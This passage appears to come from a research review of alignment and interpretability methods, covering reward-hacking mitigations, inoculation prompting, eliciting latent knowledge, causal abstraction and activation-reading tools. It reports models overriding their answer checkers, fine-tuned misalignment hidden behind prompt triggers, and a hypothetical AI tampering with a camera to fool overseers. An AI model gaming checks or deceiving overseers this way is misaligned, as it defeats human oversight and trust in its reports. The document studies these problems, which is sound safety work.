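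Independent results on reward hacking are mixed. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found that simple penalties based on probes or language-model judges often failed to stop reward hacking. So the success in Countdown may depend on details of the task or method.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* reports more success with a constraint that doesn't specify any concept. During training, a KL penalty keeps the model's word predictions on the prompt close to those of the original model, while its answers can still change. Across three tasks, this kept reward hacking below 3%, compared with up to 100% after ordinary training, without reducing accuracy. The experiments suggest that models learn to hack partly by changing how they represent the task. If so, developers might be able to prevent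 some hacks without knowing in advance what they will look like.

### Traits that return with the right prompt

Inoculation prompting is probably the most practical of the four methods, because it changes only the text of the training prompts. Two research groups introduced it in 2025. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) reports that Anthropic has used the method in high-risk training for Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

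Removing one specific permission from a prompt can greatly change a model's behaviour. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), the training prompts included a sentence allowing two models to override the function that checked their answers, and the models did so almost every time. When the researchers removed that sentence, the models almost never cheated.

But a test without the training prompt can miss the problem. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 answers that matched facts from Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a favourite composer. The 90 questions all asked for the answer in an unusual format. When the model was asked for its name and told to use that format, it said "Hitler" 31% of the time.

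The team then repeated the training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Seven of the ten resulting models now gave that name in at most 1% of answers without the instruction, but almost every time with it. Even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", often brought the name back, although results varied a lot between models.

In the flattery example, removing the instruction returned the model exactly to its starting rate. These results show that the simple account is incomplete, because training can also teach the model to connect the trait with the instruction, and a similar prompt can then bring out the trait. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) supports this explanation. Prompts that brought a suppressed behaviour back more strongly produced activations closer to those of the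 original training prompt.

Changing the mix of examples has a similar weakness. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mix of 20% insecure code examples and 80% ordinary helpful conversations. On standard questions, the model gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time. When the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, the rate was 22.3%. Developers who tested only ordinary conversations would have concluded that the helpful examples had solved the problem.

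Training a model on answers it wrote itself reduced the effect in some cases. In one test, GPT-4.1 learned to give obviously false answers under an inoculation prompt. When that prompt was restored, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 11.6% of the time if it had written its own training answers, and 21.6% of the time if another model had written them. Including written reasoning in the training data also helped, but neither change eliminated the effect.

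Inoculation prompting is also limited because it needs a prompt that makes the model show the unwanted trait. Riché and colleagues tested three cases where such prompts didn't work well: a cipher the model hadn't learned, hate speech that a safety-trained model refused to write, and a model that hadn't been trained to follow instructions. Inoculation prompting was among the weakest methods in these cases, while preventative steering succeeded in two of the three.

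Riché and colleagues' own method, the inoculation adapter, succeeded in all three. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that developers train to produce the unwanted trait, attach while the model learns the task, and then remove. Because it isn't a prompt, a user can't type it back in, and it left fewer and weaker triggers than inoculation prompting did. But when Africa and Holmes tried it on advice about extreme sports, it reduced the response to the typed trigger in two of three models and also erased the trait they wanted to keep.

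*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tried to make the training prompt impossible for users to type by using a special token. Ordinary phrases that resembled the prompt, such as "You are an AI assistant in quarantine mode", still increased misaligned behaviour.

Africa and Holmes had more success with a new token, which they first taught to the unmodified model through examples with and without the unwanted trait. They compared it with an improved form of inoculation prompting that also includes clean examples. On their main tasks, typing the English training instruction brought back misaligned answers 12% to 32% of the time with the improved prompting and at most 8% of the time with the new token. However, the token failed to prevent sycophancy and harassment, and one of the three models lost part of the wanted trait when trained with it.

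Africa and Holmes conclude that their token leaves the trait in the model but hides it behind an input users can't reach. An attacker with access to the weights could still recover part of the trait in two of the three models. They also tested a version of gradient routing, which deletes the part of the model that learned the trait. With this method, less of the trait appeared in ordinary use, but two of the three models also kept less of what the data were supposed to teach.

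## Can human reasons be matched to what a model computes?

A rule such as "never diagnose from signs of treatment" controls a classifier only if "signs of treatment" picks out something the classifier computes. Training gives a network whatever internal quantities reduce its loss, and these may not match a radiologist's categories. The network might have one quantity for drains, several that each respond to drains at a different angle, or one that mixes drains with the brightness of the film. Editing the drain out of a film would reveal reliance on it in any of these cases. But developers need to know which case applies if they want to write the rule into the network or trust its reports about itself.

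### Reporting the truth or predicting what people believe

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives the best-known statement of the problem. It describes a hypothetical AI that operates a vault containing a diamond. One part of the AI, the predictor, predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible plan, and the AI carries out plans whose predicted video would look good to a person. One such plan could involve tampering with the camera to hide a thief taking the diamond. To predict that video accurately, the predictor must represent the tampering in some form. The developers therefore train a second part, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" from the predictor's internal activity.

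The developers can train the reporter only on cases where people are sure of the answer, and two very different reporters would have identical training loss on those cases. A direct translator finds whatever the predictor uses to represent the diamond and converts it into an answer. A human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the video and gives that as its answer. Their answers differ only when the video would fool a person, which is when the developers most need the truth. If the labellers make mistakes, training will favour the simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes.

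Human belief is confounded with the truth here, just as the drain was confounded with the condition of the lung in the X-rays. Counterexamples are harder to get, though, because someone would have to label cases that people get wrong.

Christiano and colleagues look for a penalty that would make training prefer the translator to the simulator, but for each one they try, they find a case where it fails. A penalty on complexity would favor the translator if converting the predictor's concepts into human ones took less machinery than modeling human reasoning, which the simulator has to do. But the conversion can become more complex as the predictor does. If people think in terms of diamonds and the predictor tracks individual atoms, the translator could need more machinery than the simulator.

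Another idea is to penalise a reporter for waiting until the predictor has worked out the video, because the translator only needs information about the diamond. A bad reporter can avoid the penalty by answering "safe" as soon as it is clear either that the diamond is safe or that people will believe it is. If a thief has already tampered with the camera, the second condition holds before the theft happens.

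They built these counterexamples for the worst case, which shows that a penalty could fail but not how often it would. They also consider some approaches more hopeful than others, particularly penalties on computing time. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe a later strategy, which rewards reporters for being sensitive to what is really happening. For example, two situations might produce the same video, one with the diamond safe and one with a hacked camera hiding its theft. The simulator must give the same answer in both, while the translator can tell them apart. However, rewarding different answers doesn't by itself make those answers true.

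### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction makes precise the claim that a human term refers to something a network uses. Researchers write down a simple algorithm with named intermediate steps and assign each step to a part of the network. They then check whether changing that part affects the network's answer in the same way that changing the step affects the algorithm's answer.

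The usual check is an interchange intervention, which copies one part's activations from a run on a source input, s, into a run on a base input, b. Researchers do the same with the matching step of the algorithm and compare the answers. If V is the step and h the part, the algorithm A is an abstraction of the network N when

A(b; V ← V(s)) = N(b; h ← h(s))

for every pair of inputs. The share of pairs for which this holds is the interchange intervention accuracy.

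*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes a small network that fails this check while getting every answer right. The network decides whether two statements are both true. It computes one number for each statement and answers "true" if they add up to more than 1. When both statements are true, the numbers are 0.5 and 0.55, so the sum is 1.05. When only the first is true, its number is 0.45. The first statement is true in both cases, so copying its number from the second case into the first should not change the answer. But the sum falls to exactly 1, and the answer changes to "false". This happens because the first number also carries a little information about the second statement, as scores in a concept bottleneck can carry information about more than their own concept.

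The interchange intervention accuracy here is 81.25%. Interchange intervention training uses the same comparison as a loss, so the network learns to give the algorithm's answer after each swap. One update brought the accuracy to 100% without changing the answer to any ordinary input.

A harder test used grids of four handwritten digits, in which the top-left digit indicated which of the other three the network should report. In training, certain digits never appeared in certain positions (for example, no 1, 2 or 3 at the top right), and the test grids contained these missing combinations.

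| Training | Correct on test grids | Interchange intervention accuracy on test grids |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 20.6% |
| Ordinary, with classifiers that read each digit from the activations | 0.0% | 20.5% |
| Ordinary, with digits swapped between training images | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Interchange interventions | 93.9% | 94.9% |
| Interchange interventions and classifiers | 96.0% | 96.6% |

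Making each digit readable from the activations didn't help by itself, which is further evidence that encoding a concept is different from relying on it. Swapping parts of the images did nearly as well as swapping activations, so developers could have got most of the benefit by working at the level of inputs. The success of interchange training also depended on swapping activations between positions, which teaches the network that a digit means the same thing wherever it appears. Without those swaps, the network got 0.09% of the test grids right.

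Another of the team's tasks was to judge whether one sentence implies another. When the team swapped phrases between training sentences, the networks answered very well but had very low interchange intervention accuracy. They reached correct answers without using the intended step, at least where the researchers looked for it.

Somebody has to choose that place. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025), which proposes the method for patients with diabetes, notes that different choices can give different results. The inputs also limit what the model can learn from the training. Suppose a hospital assigns the step "lung sign present" to one part of its classifier and trains with swaps between films in which the sign and the drain are either both present or both absent. That part could represent the drain instead, and every swap would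 still give the answer that the algorithm requires.

### When any network matches any algorithm

In interchange training, developers first choose which part of the network should represent a concept, then train the network to match. Researchers who study an already trained network have to find that part. Because a concept often involves many neurons at once, they apply a reversible map to a layer's activations, swap some of the resulting numbers and then undo the map.

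If the map between an algorithm and a network can be arbitrarily complicated, finding a match doesn't show that the network uses the algorithm. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that some such map will match any algorithm for a task to any network that performs the task. The proof mainly assumes that every layer keeps different inputs distinguishable, that for any answer each layer has some activations that produce it, and that the network is large enough to have a part for every step of the algorithm. The map can then, in effect, recognise the input, carry out the algorithm itself and choose activations that lead to the required answer, so the map does the computation that researchers attribute to the network.

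Suppose a classifier diagnoses only from drains, and drains and collapsed lungs always occur together in a set of films. If the classifier's layers still keep the films distinguishable, the theorem provides a map under which the classifier counts as diagnosing from the lung.

The experiments went further than the theorem because they included networks that couldn't do the task. In one experiment, a language model had to complete sentences such as "Kristi gave it to" with the name of the other person in the story. With a complicated enough map, Sutter and colleagues perfectly matched a sensible algorithm for this task to untrained models with random weights.

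A match is somewhat more informative when the map is restricted. If the map is linear, so that it can only rotate or reflect the activations, the match stays poor for an untrained model and improves roughly as the model learns the task. This restriction assumes that networks store concepts along directions, and Sutter and colleagues admit that they can't formally justify preferring it. Linear maps also sometimes matched the algorithm more often than the model got the task right. A second restriction is that the map must work on new kinds of input. A complicated map fitted on sentences with one set of names failed on sentences with another set.

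A linear map would miss a product code like the one that Fel and colleagues found in their bird classifier. A hospital that allows only linear maps might therefore fail to notice that its classifier still uses chest drains. If it allows any map, it could wrongly conclude that the classifier relies on the lungs. Testing a simple map on films from another hospital would be a sensible compromise.

### The best detector is a poor constraint

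Even if a concept does lie along a single direction, developers can easily pick the wrong one. Suppose a layer stores two numbers for each film,

a = d + n and b = n,

where d is 1 if there is a drain and 0 if not, and n is the film's brightness. The difference a − b equals d exactly, so a perfect drain detector reads along the direction (1, −1). But adding a drain changes only a, so it moves the activations along (1, 0).

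A reliance penalty along the detector's direction is zero for any readout that weights both numbers equally. The score a + b would therefore incur no penalty, although a drain raises it by a full point. A penalty along (1, 0) forces the weight on a to zero, so the drain no longer affects the score. The detector uses b to cancel the brightness, and that cancellation is unrelated to how the drain affects the score.

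Fel and colleagues use "pattern" for the direction in which the concept moves the activations and "filter" for the direction that best detects the concept. If v is the pattern and Σ is the covariance of the activations, the filter points along Σ⁻¹v. The two directions generally differ unless the activations vary equally in every direction. One can estimate the pattern by subtracting the average activation without the concept from the average with it, provided other factors are balanced.

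They compared the two directions on the birds that always matched their backgrounds, freezing the image network and training only the readout. Worst-group accuracy was about 90% when they penalised reliance along the difference of averages, and about 80% when they used the direction from a logistic probe fitted to the same images.

The team also tried a range of directions in between and beyond, each chosen to maximise

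R²(v) · V(v)^γ.

Here R² measures how well the position along v predicts the background, and V measures how much the activations vary along v. Setting γ to 0 gives the best linear detector, but the constraint worked worst at that setting, with worst-group accuracy of 61% to 63%. Setting γ to 1 gives the difference of averages. Accuracy stayed high for γ between 1 and 2 and fell above 2, as the direction turned towards variation unrelated to the background.

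As with Zou and colleagues' detector of pleasantness, a probe's accuracy poorly predicted how well it could be used to control the model. Yet accuracy is the evidence developers are most likely to have, because that is how they usually evaluate probes.

### Letting a language model choose the features

The methods above start with a concept someone has already named. In their chest X-ray experiment, Fel and colleagues instead started with the network's own features and asked a language model which looked suspicious.

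The team used 1,152 chest X-rays from CheXpert, half showing both a collapsed lung and a drain and half showing neither. They kept an image network pretrained on X-rays frozen and trained only a linear readout. A sparse autoencoder split the network's activations into 12,288 features, and the team kept the 120 that best separated collapsed from healthy lungs. They showed Claude Opus 5.5 the five X-rays that most activated each of these features, with the active regions highlighted, and had it score the feature from 0 to 10.

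In one version of the prompt, the team explained that drains were the problem and asked how specifically a feature marked a tube or line. In the other, they didn't mention drains and asked only whether the feature marked something that wasn't itself evidence of a collapsed lung. They kept features that scored at least 8, which left 24 for the first prompt and 38 for the second, with 18 in common. The second set also included features for heart-monitor leads, printed text and the edges of images. A hospital that had forgotten about the metal clip on its drains might find it with the second prompt.

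The team then used the chosen features to rank 600 other films and compared the model's activations for high-scoring and low-scoring ones. This comparison gave a main direction and several others, and the team penalised reliance on all of them together.

The readout's worst-group accuracy was 33.3% without correction and 56.0% after training on balanced data. Penalties along a direction derived from drain labels closed most of this gap, and with the language model's features, several penalties matched or exceeded the balanced result. Sets of eight directions worked better than single ones, perhaps because drains enter from different sides or because the model was using several shortcuts. The word "drain" did correspond to something in this network, but not to a single direction.

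We can partly check whether the language model understood the features correctly. Neither prompt showed the model any labels, yet the directions from each prompt contained almost all of the direction that the drain labels gave (98% of its length). This is good evidence that the model's descriptions picked out drains.

The experiment is weaker evidence that a hospital could use the method. Even the balanced readout was only 56% accurate for its worst group, which is hardly better than guessing between two answers, so it would be useless for those patients. Each group in the test set had only 25 patients, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by four points. The process also wasn't fully automatic, because the team used drain labels to assemble the 600 balanced films and to choose settings on a validation set.

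### Concepts without a human name

The language model could flag only features it could describe. A network may also use concepts that people have no word for, and a rule written in existing words cannot precisely permit or forbid them.

People may be able to learn some of the concepts that a model uses but that humans have no name for. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for new concepts in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. They searched its activations for directions associated with its preferred lines of play, and kept those that another network could learn from examples and that human games did not already explain well. Four grandmasters then studied positions that illustrated these concepts, and all four got better at choosing AlphaZero's moves in new positions. This evidence comes from a very small group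 of exceptional players.

People could also invent the missing word. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added new words to Google's Gemma-3-4B. They trained only the numbers that represent each new word, using requests such as "Give me a ___ answer" followed by answers of the right kind. On seven simple concepts, including flattery and short answers, the new words closed on average 92% of the gap between the model's normal answers and the training examples.

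The model could often describe what a word meant to it, although it had never seen a definition. To test these descriptions, the researchers put each one into the prompt in place of the word. The longer descriptions produced 83% of the difference on average. But for a word that made the model use "like" more often, the description produced only 32%, compared with 103% for the word itself.

When asked for synonyms of a word that meant "in a single sentence", Gemma suggested "lack". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" then cut its average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the same request cut the median answer of a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. No English speaker would use "lack" this way, and Hewitt and colleagues call it a machine-only synonym. This should worry anyone who writes principles for models. If models can share a meaning that people don't, a familiar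 word in a constitution might also have effects its writers didn't intend. Trying the word in many prompts might reveal those effects, but reading the text wouldn't.

### Reading activations in plain language

Researchers have begun to train language models to translate activations into text, which would avoid a fixed list of concepts. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes models that take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. In one example, a model had learned to make users guess a secret word without saying it. The oracle identified the game and the word, "tree", from the activations.

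An oracle might instead infer its answer from what the activations reveal about the prompt, without learning how the model uses that information. Such an oracle resembles the human simulator, since it gives a plausible answer without having to translate anything. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that on some existing tests, descriptions of activations contained nothing that the describing model couldn't get from the original text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) identifies problems with the usual training data and objective, and proposes partial remedies, such as supplying activations from several layers.

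Anthropic's natural language autoencoders don't need questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two language models together. The first turns an activation h into a text z, and the second turns the text back into an activation, ĥ(z). Training minimises the average of

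‖h − ĥ(z)‖².

A text that allows a good reconstruction must carry much of the information in the activation. The trained systems recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

The team can also test whether a text describes something the model uses. In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme that began with a man who "saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the text describing its activations at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse, along with related words, and converted the original and edited texts back into activations. When they added the difference to Claude's own activations, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The intervention worked only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd.

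The training objective doesn't require the text to be true. The first model could write in any code that the second can decode. To keep the text readable, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both models on summaries written by Claude. The post *how robust are natural language autoencoders* tested how much this initial training matters, using the small model Qwen2.5-7B. When Claude wrote deliberately false summaries instead, the finished system still recovered 68% of the variation, compared with 70% after normal initial training, but 99.3% of its claims about the text were implausible.

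Even after a normal start, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during training. Anthropic's larger system did much better, with 64% of its claims about the general theme plausible, but only 24% of its claims about details. Both systems in the Qwen test usually quoted the last word correctly, which may account for much of the reconstruction. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the rest of the text is accurate, just as a perfect match under an unrestricted map is weak evidence that a model uses a particular algorithm.

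The readouts can still help researchers decide what to check. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the readouts suggested that it was representing the user as a native Russian speaker. The researchers then searched the training data and found faulty examples in which the prompts had been translated into English but the answers had not.
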